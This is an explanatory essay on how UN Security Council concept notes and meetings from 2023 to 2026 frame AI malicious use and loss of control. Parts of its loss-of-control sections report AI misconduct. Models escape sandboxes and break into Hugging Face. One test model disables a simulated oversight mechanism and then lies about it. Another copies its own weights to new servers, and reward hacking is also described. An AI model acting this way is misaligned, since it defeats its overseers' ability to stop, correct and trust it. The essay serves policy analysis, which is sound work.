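# Concept notes for UN Security Council meetings on AI: how states frame malicious use and loss of control

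## What a concept note is, and the Council's meetings on AI since 2023

A concept note is a short, non-binding paper in which the state chairing a United Nations Security Council meeting explains the topic and sets out questions for speakers to answer. Council presidents write these notes on all kinds of subjects, and since July 2023 they have written them for meetings on artificial intelligence (AI). Two dangers come up in the papers and speeches around these meetings. Malicious use is when a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Loss of control is when an AI system acts outside its limits in a way that the people responsible cannot reliably stop or correct. Because the Council deals with threats to international peace and security, a state that wants it to discuss AI has to describe AI as such a threat, and usually first does so in the concept note.

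### Who sits on the Council and how it votes

The Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, which includes every UN member state, elects the other ten for two-year terms, five each year. The record of one AI meeting, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), lists the ten elected members in December 2024: Algeria, Ecuador, Guyana, Japan, Malta, Mozambique, the Republic of Korea, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Switzerland.

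The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members in the English alphabetical order of their names. Each member holds it roughly once every fifteen months, so an elected member can expect one or two turns during its term. The president draws up the month's programme of work and chairs the meetings. France's ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, had the job of presenting the September 2026 programme to reporters, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). Most presidencies also pick one or two "signature events" on a subject their government cares about, and a minister or head of state often chairs these in the ambassador's place. That person both runs the meeting and speaks for their own country. President Lee Jae Myung of the Republic of Korea, for example, chaired an AI debate in September 2025 and also gave a speech "in his national capacity", according to the United Nations'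 *10005th Meeting (PM)*.

Each member has one vote. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a procedural decision needs nine votes out of fifteen, whoever casts them. Any other decision also needs nine, but a permanent member can veto it by voting against it. An abstention by a permanent member does not block a decision. For example, *U.N. Security Council Draft Resolution S/2024/835* (2024), which demanded a ceasefire in Gaza, failed on 20 November 2024 because the United States voted against it, although the other fourteen members voted for it.

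This makes it far easier to hold a meeting on AI than to agree on a formal outcome. Putting a subject on the agenda is a procedural matter, so no permanent member can block a discussion by its own vote. The presidencies that convened the formal AI meetings of 2024 and 2025 placed the subject under a broad existing agenda item, "Maintenance of international peace and security", and members adopted the agenda without a vote at the start of each meeting. A resolution on AI would be a substantive matter and open to the veto, as would binding measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that allows the Council to impose sanctions or authorise force once it has found a threat to the peace. A presidential statement, which the president reads out on behalf of the Council, has less legal weight than a resolution. In one respect it is harder to get, because all fifteen members must agree to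 it and an elected member can hold it up as easily as a permanent one.

### The British note of July 2023, part by part

The United Kingdom wrote the concept note for the Council's first formal meeting on AI. The four-page note (S/2023/528) follows a pattern common to concept notes.

A concept note comes with a covering letter. In the *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023), Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador to the UN, told the Secretary-General that her country, as Council president for July, intended to hold a briefing on Tuesday 18 July on "Artificial intelligence: opportunities and risks for international peace and security". She asked him to circulate the letter and its annex as a document of the Council, which gives a note its "S/" number and a permanent place in the UN's files. The document came out on 17 July, the day before the meeting.

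The annex is the note itself. Its background section is a primer for diplomats, written about eight months after the release of ChatGPT. Britain explained that developers train large language models on very large data sets, that the newest models handled images and speech as well as text, and that AI was moving from systems built for one task to models that could do many. It also cited a Bloomberg forecast that the generative AI market would grow from $40 billion in 2022 to $1.3 trillion by 2032.

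The note's next five paragraphs cover opportunities. AI might flag ceasefire breaches in real time, make mine clearance more accurate, or let a mediator consult a large group of people in their own dialects. The UN's refugee agency was already using predictive software, Project Jetson, to forecast where people would flee. Britain also saw uses in monitoring sanctions and checking for weapons proliferation, and in areas well beyond the Council's usual business, such as drug discovery, weather prediction, education and tackling financial crime.

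The section on risks is a little shorter, at four paragraphs. It covers the misuse of advanced systems in cyberattacks and weapons design, military adoption of AI, fabricated video, and the hijacking of poorly secured systems.

Under "The role of the Security Council", Britain suggested that members could champion AI's potential in preventing conflict, offer civil society experts a platform, affirm the importance of international cooperation, and take account of AI "in relevant mandates and resolutions". Only the last of these would change a text with legal force, for example by adding a task to a peacekeeping mission's mandate. Britain did not use the section to propose a resolution on AI itself or any duty on the companies that build it.

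Three guiding questions follow for speakers to answer. Britain asked how members could promote safe and responsible development of AI while seizing its benefits for sustainable development. It also asked how AI could strengthen the UN's own peace and security work, and what precautions UN missions might need. Finally, it asked how the Council could "better monitor and prevent the emerging risk" that AI would make conflicts and instability worse. Only the third question is chiefly about danger, and that danger is conflict among people. A speaker could discuss a model escaping its developers' control, but only by interpreting the question more broadly than it was written.

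The note ends with the format and the speakers. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, would chair. The briefers would be António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic; and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

### What a note can settle

A presidency can use its note to set the theme, the order of topics, the questions and, in practice, the outside speakers. These choices matter because a diplomat drafting a minister's speech starts from the note, and someone else has to raise any topic it leaves out. The choice of briefers also determines much of what members hear before they speak. In July 2023, one of the three briefers came from an AI company. In September 2026, under France's presidency, the heads of three AI companies took part. Sam Altman of OpenAI attended in person, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and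 Clément Delangue of Hugging Face joined by video link.

But speakers do not have to follow a concept note. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, briefed the Council in December 2024 at a meeting for which the United States had asked about safeguards for military AI, among other things. According to the Council's record, he used his briefing to argue for free, open-source models and did not discuss military uses.

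The chair also cannot settle the members' positions in advance, even on whether the Council should discuss AI. Security Council Report, an independent organisation in New York that follows the Council's work, publishes a preview before most meetings. It forecast disagreement on this question before the British meeting, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and again before the American and Korean ones. The British note stated without argument that the Council "has a role to play".

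Any outcome requires a separate negotiation. During its presidency in October 2024, Switzerland secured the agreement of all fifteen members to a presidential statement (S/PRST/2024/6) that committed the Council to consider scientific advances more systematically. The statement was about science in general. In August 2025, Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed three Council documents on AI: the Swiss statement and the verbatim records of the British and American meetings. It listed no resolution and no presidential statement specifically about AI.

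### Briefings, open debates and Arria-formula meetings

The Council's meeting formats grew out of practice and are not defined in the Charter. Members have written that practice down in a document known as note 507. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Press Statement on Adoption of Revised Presidential Note 507* (2017) records one of the note's revisions, in August 2017; the previous one was in 2010.

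At a briefing, invited officials or experts speak first and the fifteen members respond. Other states normally just listen. The Council invites the experts under rule 39 of its rules of procedure, which lets it hear people who can give it information. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, cited only that rule when he opened the December 2024 meeting.

An open debate also lets states outside the Council speak if they ask to, under rule 37. President Lee cited both rules in September 2025, as the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) shows. Adding these speakers makes the meeting longer. That transcript covers three hours on 24 September. The recording of the next day's sitting, the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), lasts another three, and the Council needed a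 further fifty minutes on 26 September to finish the list of speakers, according to the United Nations' *La inteligencia artificial y la paz y la seguridad internacionales* (2025). The presidency largely chooses between the two formats. Less than a month before the Korean meeting, Security Council Report still expected a briefing.

An Arria-formula meeting is an informal gathering of Council members. One or more members host it and invite the others, along with any experts or states they would like to hear. It is named after Diego Arria, a Venezuelan ambassador who started the custom in 1992. There is no agenda to adopt, no vote and no official record, and the host need not hold the presidency. Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted one on AI in December 2023, while Ecuador was president. The informality makes these meetings useful for trying out ideas but harder to follow afterwards.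 At the April 2025 Arria-formula meeting, one participant pointed out that some Council committees already had the task of periodically reviewing threats from new technologies, and suggested that the whole Council might do the same. Security Council Report relayed the suggestion without naming the country that made it.

### The meetings since 2023

Council members had discussed related technologies before Britain's meeting. China, Kenya and Mexico held an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies in May 2021, and over the next year the Council held formal meetings on cybersecurity, technology in peacekeeping, and technology and security. The table begins in July 2023 because Security Council Report counts the British briefing as the first formal meeting on AI.

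| Date | Convener | Format | Theme | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Briefing | Artificial intelligence: opportunities and risks for international peace and security | Note S/2023/528; record S/PV.9381 |
| 19 December 2023 | Albania, United Arab Emirates | Arria-formula | AI's effect on hate speech, disinformation and misinformation | No official record |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Briefing | Artificial intelligence and the maintenance of international peace and security | Note without an S/ number; record S/PV.9821 |
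| 4 April 2025 | Greece, France, Republic of Korea | Arria-formula | Safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI for maintaining international peace and security | No official record |
| 24 September 2025, resumed on 25 and 26 September | Republic of Korea | Open debate | Artificial intelligence and international peace and security | Note S/2025/593 (10005th meeting) |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Briefing | Artificial intelligence and international security | Press release SC/16462; note number not cited |
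| 24 November 2026 | Latvia, by rotation of the presidency | Open debate | Conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change | Not cited |

Three of these rows need some explanation, starting with December 2024. The United Nations announced a ministerial-level briefing as a signature event of the American presidency, which would normally mean a concept note. There was an American note, but Blinken did not mention it when he opened the meeting, whereas nine months later President Lee drew members' attention to the Korean note by its number. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which appeared the day before the meeting, summarises the American note and gives four of its questions, on responsible development, governance that also narrows digital divides, safeguards for military AI, and how to limit risks without a "patchwork" of rules that might hamper innovation.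 Security Council Report's *Concept Note* (2024), the entry for the note in the same organisation's document library, files it under "Other" and gives no S/ number. The most likely explanation is that Washington sent the note to the other members but never asked the Secretary-General to issue it as a Council document, which Britain had done with its own note.

That leaves Security Council Report's summary as the guide to what the Americans asked, and a summary can differ from the original text. The British note can be used to check for such differences, because both the note and a summary of it are available. Security Council Report's 2023 preview listed online hate speech among the risks and referred to misuse by "states and non-state actors", but neither phrase occurs in the note that Britain circulated. The preview also omitted half of the second guiding question, the part about precautions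 for UN missions. These slips are small, and the preview may have been based on an earlier draft, but they are a reason for caution about the American questions and the Korean ones. *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also from Security Council Report, summarises the Korean questions in the same way. According to that summary, one of them was about the most immediate risks from the misuse of AI and how the Council could use its "tools and mandates" against them. The British questions and the four American ones in the earlier summary are less direct about misuse and about what the Council itself could do to counter it.

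The second row of the table covers France's meeting of 23 September 2026. In *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, Joris de Mooij calls it a ministerial-level briefing and the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control. The theme in the table comes from Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Neither account cites a document number for a French concept note, and SC/16462 is only the number of the UN's press release about the meeting. Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister who chaired the meeting, wrote in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that he called it after serious accidents in the summer of 2026 involving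 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By contrast, Britain wrote in its 2023 note that the more general AI technologies experts feared were "as yet undeveloped".

The meeting of 24 November 2026 is a borderline case because it was not an AI meeting in the sense that the French one was. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) describes the subject as conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change, and Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a republished UN News item, lists drones and disinformation alongside AI. Guterres still used the meeting to ask for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods of verifying their risks, and he repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The table lists Latvia as the convener because the Council presidency rotates alphabetically and passed from France in September to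 Greece in October and Latvia in November.

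## Malicious use: people who use AI to cause harm

Malicious use has a longer history in the Council's papers than loss of control, the other danger that France brought to the Council in September 2026. Britain gave examples in 2023 and the Republic of Korea in 2025, but neither defined it. A workable definition has three elements: a human actor, an intention to harm, and an AI system that makes the harm easier to cause or larger. A gang that uses a language model to write code for breaking into a hospital's computers clearly meets this definition.

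Malicious use requires a person who directs the AI and intends harm. In July 2026, as Barrot recounts, OpenAI's models got past barriers meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Council members in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (2026) that AI agents had recently done things that "would be crimes if committed by a human". No human had told the models to attack anyone, so incidents like this belong under loss of control. If an engineer installs faulty code from a chatbot and unintentionally shuts down a power station, that is an accident, even though it may do more damage than most criminals do.

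The AI system's contribution is usually the hardest element to establish, because it requires comparing what the attacker did with what they could have done using a search engine, a textbook or ordinary hacking software. Researchers call the difference "uplift". For example, a fraudster gains a lot from a model that lets him write convincingly in languages he doesn't speak, but very little if he would have sent the same emails anyway.

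The Council's papers mostly use the word "misuse", which is broader than "malicious use" because it can also include carelessness and breaking the rules. Some of the disagreements below come from that difference.

### How the list of harms changed between 2023 and 2026

The British and Korean notes can be compared word for word. Ambassador Jihoon Cha sent the Korean note to the Secretary-General with the *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025). For France, the table relies on two summaries. The Center on International Cooperation summarised France's argument in September 2026, and Souad Kilani summarised Ambassador Jérôme Bonnafont's November 2026 statement to the Council in *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), for the Moroccan news site Labass.

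| Text | Harms | Actors |
|---|---|---|
| British note, July 2023 | Biosecurity risks, cyberattacks, disinformation, design of weapons of mass destruction, hijacking of AI systems | "Malign actors", "actors in conflict" |
| Korean note, September 2025 | Disinformation, cyberattacks, design of new types of weapons of mass destruction | None |
| French argument, September 2026, as the Center on International Cooperation summarises it | Easier access to dangerous expertise in the cyber, biological and chemical fields | None in the summary |
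| French statement, November 2026, as Kilani summarises it | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, disinformation, terrorist use, AI in the design of ballistic missiles | Terrorists; states only through examples |

Britain called its main list "AI frontier risks", meaning risks from the newest capabilities. The four items are not all clearly malicious uses. Only the one on cyberattacks contains the word "misuse", and "the intersection of AI and biosecurity" could equally refer to a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. The items also overlap, since a biological weapon is a weapon of mass destruction. The list directly follows a sentence on expert warnings that future AI might "endanger humanity", so a reader could take the four items as examples of that much larger danger.

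Britain gave disinformation the most space in its note. It described how fabricated images, video and audio could help parties to a conflict spread fear and division, for example by interfering in an election, and could put peacekeepers at risk. It also cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of UN peacekeepers thought false information severely affected their work and threatened their safety. This is the note's only figure on harm, and it is weak evidence about AI because the survey covered false information of every kind, most of which people produced without generative models.

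Korea's concept note covers malicious use in only part of one sentence. It calls AI "the ultimate dual-use technology", meaning that it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, and contrasts a short list of misuses with benefits such as peacekeeping and humanitarian work. Unlike the British note, it doesn't list biosecurity, elections or hijacked systems as separate items. It adds the phrase "new types of weapons of mass destruction", which is broader than the British wording because it also covers weapons that nobody has built yet.

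But Korea's note also introduced misuse earlier, in its second sentence, whereas Britain's spent five paragraphs on opportunities before mentioning any risks. Korea also asked speakers directly about the "most urgent risks associated with the misuse" of AI. Delegations could therefore raise bioweapons or attacks on power grids in direct answer to that question, even though the note itself said little about either.

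The briefers gave details that Korea had left out. According to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*, Guterres warned that cyberattacks using AI could disable critical infrastructure within minutes and that faked audio and video could set off a diplomatic crisis. Bengio told members that AI could make it easier to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design disinformation campaigns. He said this was "already happening" with cyberattacks.

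In 2026, France focused on how AI could enable harm, arguing that it makes dual-use expertise easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. On this view, the danger is that many more people could do what only trained specialists could do before. France also named chemical weapons, which the two earlier notes had not. Disinformation does not appear in the Center on International Cooperation's short summary of the French case, but the subject returned in November, when Bonnafont asked for peacekeeping missions to have stronger means of dealing with it.

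Loss of control, rather than misuse, was probably France's main reason for calling the September meeting. Barrot wrote that he called it because of the summer's accidents, which involved no human attacker. Before the meeting, a European diplomat told Reuters that the main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of AI "losing control", according to the Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*. Still, misuse was important to the argument for holding the meeting at the Council. The Council has dealt with weapons proliferation and terrorism for decades, so a technology that spreads weapons expertise is much closer to its usual work than a model that cheats on a test.

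According to Xinhua, Dario Amodei told the meeting that the two major risks were misuse, including the development of biological weapons, and loss of control. Bengio also named "catastrophic misuse" and loss of control, but added concentration of power, which was not one of the two subjects France had set for the meeting.

### Terrorists, criminals and states

Neither the British nor the Korean note names a country, an armed group or even a type of offender such as terrorists or criminals. The British note comes closest with "actors in conflict", which could mean a government, a rebel movement or a militia.

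The Council is more specific when it discusses terrorism. On 11 September 2026, twelve days before the AI meeting and also under France's presidency, it held a counter-terrorism briefing to mark 25 years since the 9/11 attacks. According to a UN News item on Global Issues, the briefers were expected to concentrate on militants' growing use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms to recruit people and plan attacks. Members also planned to adopt a presidential statement, the Council's first on terrorism in five years. Talks over the text were reportedly tense, partly over which groups to name and partly over new wording on technology. This tension is a fairly good indication of why an AI concept note leaves out names. A presidency can publish its note without anyone's agreement, but it has little reason to start an argument there if it wants a friendly discussion.

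Bonnafont was more direct in his November statement, asking the Council to keep terrorists from exploiting new technologies and to bring those technologies into the work of its sanctions committees. These committees oversee the Council's sanctions, and many keep lists of the people and organisations under them. Because sanctions apply to named targets, the Council will eventually have to identify malicious users of AI if it wants to sanction them.

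The notes largely leave out criminals without a political cause, who are prominent in the scientific literature. The main reference in that literature is the International AI Safety Report 2026, prepared with help from more than 100 independent experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. According to a summary by the CADE Project, a civil society initiative on digital policy (*Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*), the report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without the subject's consent. It also includes using AI to find software flaws, write malicious code or provide technical information that might help someone misuse biology or chemistry.

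The Council has a reasonable excuse for leaving out fraud and blackmail. These crimes ruin lives, but they are mostly police matters, and the Council's job is international peace and security. The remaining fields in the CADE Project's summary are cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, the same three as in the French argument. France's framing is therefore closer to the scientific category than Britain's or Korea's was.

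Both of the earlier notes mention disinformation, but the CADE Project's summary does not. This may only reflect how short the summary is, because Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, counted disinformation as malicious use when he briefed the Council in 2025. The difference on weapons is clearer. The notes refer to "weapons of mass destruction", a term that also includes nuclear weapons, whereas the summary mentions only biology and chemistry. The term is an obvious choice for diplomats because the Council already has rules on such weapons, but it makes the warning sound broader than the evidence behind it.

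### What the evidence shows so far

Of the three fields in the French argument, cyberattacks have the strongest evidence. People already use AI tools to find software flaws and write malicious code, according to the CADE Project's summary, and Bengio told the Council much the same in 2025. Neither gives a number of attacks, and a number alone would not show how much AI contributes, because skilled attackers found flaws and wrote malicious code long before they had AI models to help them.

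The experts conclude that the remedy will require layers of safeguards, better detection tools and stronger institutions. Most of that work falls to companies and national governments and lies well outside the Council's usual business.

Biological risk is harder to measure because the worry is about an attack that has not happened. Neither the British nor the Korean note cites a case of anyone using AI to make a biological weapon. The official assessments are instead about what models could help someone do. According to the CADE Project's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, advanced systems can give detailed technical information that might lower the barriers to biological and chemical misuse, and developers have added safeguards in response. The effect is uncertain because someone with good instructions can still fail for lack of materials, equipment or laboratory skill.

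According to the same summary, tests done before a model's release do not always predict how it behaves in the real world, and developers often withhold key information. A government that wants to know how much a given model would help a would-be poisoner therefore depends heavily on the company that sells it. The risk could be larger or smaller than the available evidence suggests, which is a good reason to want independent testing but does not justify telling the Council that such an attack is close.

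### Cases that test the definition

**A state's own cyber operation.** Suppose a government uses AI agents to find weaknesses in a neighbour's electricity network and then turns off the power. This is malicious use on the plain definition, because people intended harm and an AI system made it easier to cause, even though those people work for a government. The government will disagree, and may say that it acted in self-defence. Spying is even harder to classify, since governments routinely spy on each other and the harm is less obvious. Ahead of the Korean debate, Security Council Report found broad agreement among members that AI is a potential threat to peace "if misused". Members can easily agree on that as long as they don't discuss whose cyber operations count as misuse.

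**A hijacked AI system.** Britain warned that malign actors could take over poorly secured AI systems and shut them down or manipulate them. If an attacker turns off a hospital's diagnostic software, AI is the target of the attack, not the means, so the plain definition of malicious use doesn't apply unless the attacker also used AI to get in. But an attacker who makes a drone's navigation system steer it into a crowd is using AI maliciously, and the drone's owner is a victim.

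To the owner, though, the drone case looks like loss of control, because a system is acting outside its limits and the people responsible can't stop it. The same case can be both malicious use and loss of control. Investigators look for an intruder if they suspect the first and for a fault in the model or its safeguards if they suspect the second, but in the first hours they may have no way to tell which it is. Hugging Face would have seen much the same thing in July 2026 if the intruders had been people.

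Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and then have no reliable way to recall them or see how people use them. If a stranger uses one to attack a bank, the stranger is the malicious user. The developer did not intend harm, so it falls outside the definition even if the attack was easy to foresee. The category therefore helps assign blame but does little to identify who could have prevented the harm.

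In September 2025, Bengio warned the Council that AI could lower the barriers to weapons development. The next speaker, Yejin Choi of Stanford University, called for smaller models that would lower the barriers to entry for researchers, institutions and governments around the world. These are different barriers, but if a poorly funded laboratory can download and run a model, so can a criminal. The Council has not had to choose between wider access and preventing misuse, and France has not settled the matter either. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which France launched on 9 November, supports advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

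French policy since September has focused more on developers. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron said participants in talks in Paris backed three measures that don't require proof of a user's intent: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

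**Lawful military use that kills civilians.** The definition has a gap here. A soldier who uses AI to find and destroy an enemy tank is a human actor who intends harm and whose AI system makes it easier, so the three elements, read literally, would make every army with modern equipment a malicious user. Britain clearly didn't mean that, since it covered military adoption in a separate paragraph of its note and wrote that it brings opportunities as well as risks. "Malicious" must also mean that the harm is unlawful.

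With that condition, the case depends on the laws of war, which forbid deliberate attacks on civilians but not every attack in which civilians die. An attack on a military target can be lawful if the commander takes proper precautions and the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commander who uses AI to select civilians as targets is a malicious user and a war criminal, but one who stays within the rules is neither, even if the strike kills civilians nearby. Such a strike isn't loss of control either, if the targeting system worked as its designers intended. So the deaths that worry many people most about military AI can fall outside both threats France named. Guterres had raised military AI in 2025 without using either category. He told members that recent conflicts had become "testing grounds" for AI-powered targeting, and asked for human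 control in every use of force.

### Who decides what counts as malicious

Limiting malicious use to unlawful harm keeps the definition workable, but it also makes it easier for governments to exclude their own actions. Hardly any government admits to acting unlawfully, let alone maliciously, so states can call other countries' operations "malicious" and their own "defence" or "intelligence".

States' statements to the Council lend this objection some support. In July 2023 the United States warned against the use of AI to censor or repress people, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The concern is fair, but a democracy risks very little by raising it. Bonnafont's examples in November 2026 follow a similar pattern. According to Kilani, they were mass drone attacks on civilians and infrastructure in Ukraine and Sudan, and the use of AI to design ballistic missiles in the Middle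 East. France has its own ballistic missiles, which were not among his examples. A permanent member can also protect itself in a way other states cannot, by vetoing a resolution that condemns its conduct.

The best reply is to define the offence by the act rather than the character of the actor. The Biological Weapons Convention bans every state that has joined it from developing biological weapons, whatever its motives. Resolution 1540 requires all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors, and Amodei's proposal for an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons would work in the same way. Under rules like these, it is enough to show what a government did, without deciding whether it is malicious. Bonnafont's own statement partly took this approach, since he asked for AI that complies with the laws of war and for human control over decisions about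 life and death, and both demands apply to France.

Changing the wording would also help. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI, supported by France, Denmark and Greece. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, the statement acknowledged significant risks from the "irresponsible use" of AI. A government can be irresponsible without meaning any harm, so states would find it much harder to apply this phrase only to their enemies. Bengio more bluntly warned the Council in 2025 about "misuse or careless use" of powerful AI by any single country or company. But "irresponsible" is vaguer than "malicious", and it would be difficult to base sanctions on it.

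The reply works well for biological and chemical weapons, where the bans are nearly universal and make no exception for good intentions. It works much less well for cyber operations and disinformation, because many governments carry out both and disagree about what the law allows. The evidence that AI has helped cause harm is also strongest for cyberattacks, so the objection is strongest for a kind of malicious use that is already happening.

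## Loss of control: AI systems acting outside the limits set for them

Loss of control, unlike malicious use, can happen without anyone intending harm. The term appears in California's Senate Bill 53, in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and in the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act, according to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, adds that policymakers still don't share an understanding of what the term means in practice.

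Council members can therefore all agree that loss of control is dangerous while thinking of very different events, which may range from a coding tool ignoring an instruction to the end of human civilisation.

### Three conditions

Full loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its authorised limits, people can't stop or correct it in time, and the situation is hard to recover from. Each condition is a matter of degree, and an event can meet one without the others.

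Limits can be instructions, technical barriers or laws. A common barrier is a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment where developers test a model without letting it reach the outside world. Some breaches are trivial, such as a chatbot writing 300 words when the user asked for 200. A breach is much more serious when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, gets into another company's computers. Other cases are hard to judge because the limits were vague. If an engineer tells an agent to do "whatever it takes" to get a website working and the agent deletes the customer database in the process, the engineer will say it went too far, but the instructions arguably allowed it.

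Whether people can stop a system in time depends on how fast it does damage. An hour is enough time to stop an agent that is sending rude emails, but too long if the agent is switching off parts of an electricity grid. People can also fail to stop a system because the off switch doesn't work or because they don't realise they need to use it. Investigators need to know which happened, because a broken off switch calls for better engineering and an unnoticed problem calls for better monitoring.

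Recovery can mean regaining control of the system or repairing the damage it did. If an agent publishes a hospital's patient records, its developer can shut it down within a minute, but nobody can make the records private again. Conversely, a model that copied itself onto servers nobody could trace would be out of control even if it had not yet hurt anyone.

| Event | Conditions it meets | Description |
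|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a file that the user told it to leave alone, and the user restores the file from a backup | Outside its limits | Malfunction |
| An agent gets out of a test environment and spends several days inside another company's systems | Outside its limits; not stopped in time | Temporary loss of control |
| Copies of a model run on servers nobody can trace, and efforts to shut them down fail | Outside its limits; not stopped in time; hard to recover | Lasting loss of control |

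Under the plain definition, loss of control occurs when an AI system has broken the limits set for it and people can't reliably stop or correct it. The harder it is to recover, the worse the event is.

### The stricter scientific definition

The International AI Safety Report 2026 reserves the term "loss of control" for events like the one in the table's last row. In these scenarios, one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. If criminals steal a model and run it on their own computers, the developer has lost control of it but the criminals have not, so the report's definition makes this malicious use. The report treats the everyday misbehaviour of existing systems separately, as a reliability problem. It also sets aside "passive loss of control", in which people rely on AI for so many decisions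 that they gradually lose control without any system breaking a rule.

Severe loss of control, they argue, requires a system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and operates in a setting that gives it the chance. That chance depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities, whatever its tendencies, while an agent with access to cloud computing has many more because it might be able to set up new machines for itself.

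Researchers usually worry that an AI system will act outside its limits because it is misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intended. Misalignment can arise in training without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach that location rather than to collect the coin. Developers can also reward the wrong thing. A model rewarded for a high score may find a way to get one without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. A person could also deliberately set an AI system to escape control, which would be both malicious use and loss of control.

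The experts concluded that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not enough ability to cause a loss of control as the experts defined it. In one laboratory test they cited, a model instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false answers about it. In another, a model copied to new servers what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But agents still lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks involved in renting computing power.

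That assessment came out before the incidents of summer 2026, and parts of it are out of date. Its definition has held up better than its description of what agents could do. The experts noted that the length of task an agent could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is more than threefold growth a year.

Whether loss of control has already happened depends on the definition. Under the plain definition it has, at least briefly, but under the stricter one it remains hypothetical. A minister who calls it a present danger and a scientist who calls it hypothetical may therefore agree on all the facts and simply be using different definitions.

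### How the idea entered the Council's papers

The British note that Woodward circulated in July 2023 does not contain the phrase "loss of control", but two passages come near it. One is a warning that AI "as yet undeveloped" might endanger humanity. Britain did not explain how, so the warning could cover AI that escapes its makers' control or AI that works as intended for someone who wants to kill many people.

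In the other passage, which ends the paragraph on hijacked AI systems, Britain wanted designers to put safety and security first "to protect from both unintentional and malicious acts". The unintentional acts are probably human errors, such as a technician leaving a system unprotected by mistake, because the paragraph is about the weaknesses that leave AI systems open to outside threats. A reader who knows what happened in 2026 might instead take them to be the acts of an AI system outside its limits.

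China came closer in the meeting itself, where its representative said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The image fits the plain definition fairly well, because the rider of a runaway horse still holds the reins but can't stop it. It was still in use days before the General Assembly's session opened in September 2026, when Guterres named "runaway AI" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality, as the Center on International Cooperation reports.

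Korea's debate in September 2025 still framed danger mainly as misuse. Neither Security Council Report's summary of the Korean note nor the UN's description of the debate in *(Resumption 2) Open debate of the Security Council* mentions loss of control. The UN's description gives the spread of generative models, AI decision-support systems and AI-enabled weapon platforms as the reasons for the debate. States were to share their approaches to the "responsible development, deployment, and use" of AI. This wording implies that people control the technology and may handle it well or badly.

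The speakers raised loss of control anyway. Bengio listed it third, after concentration of power and malicious use. According to the UN's machine transcript, he spoke of misalignment and, "at its extreme", the loss of human control over advanced AI. He said that AI might one day operate irreversibly outside anyone's control, which is very close to the definition in the International AI Safety Report, which he chaired. President Lee of Korea repeated the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a cute tiger cub that may grow up to devour its owner. Lee added that AI might soon be able to judge and decide for itself.

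Other speakers touched on loss of control, although the meeting had no clear category for it. On the third day of the debate, Türkiye's deputy foreign minister distinguished "unintended mistakes" from misuse when he discussed military AI. El Salvador's representative included technical breakdowns and erratic behaviour in a list of the most critical areas of "malicious use", though neither requires malice. That may be a slip in drafting or interpretation, but it is also unsurprising, given that the meeting's only direct question about risk was about misuse.

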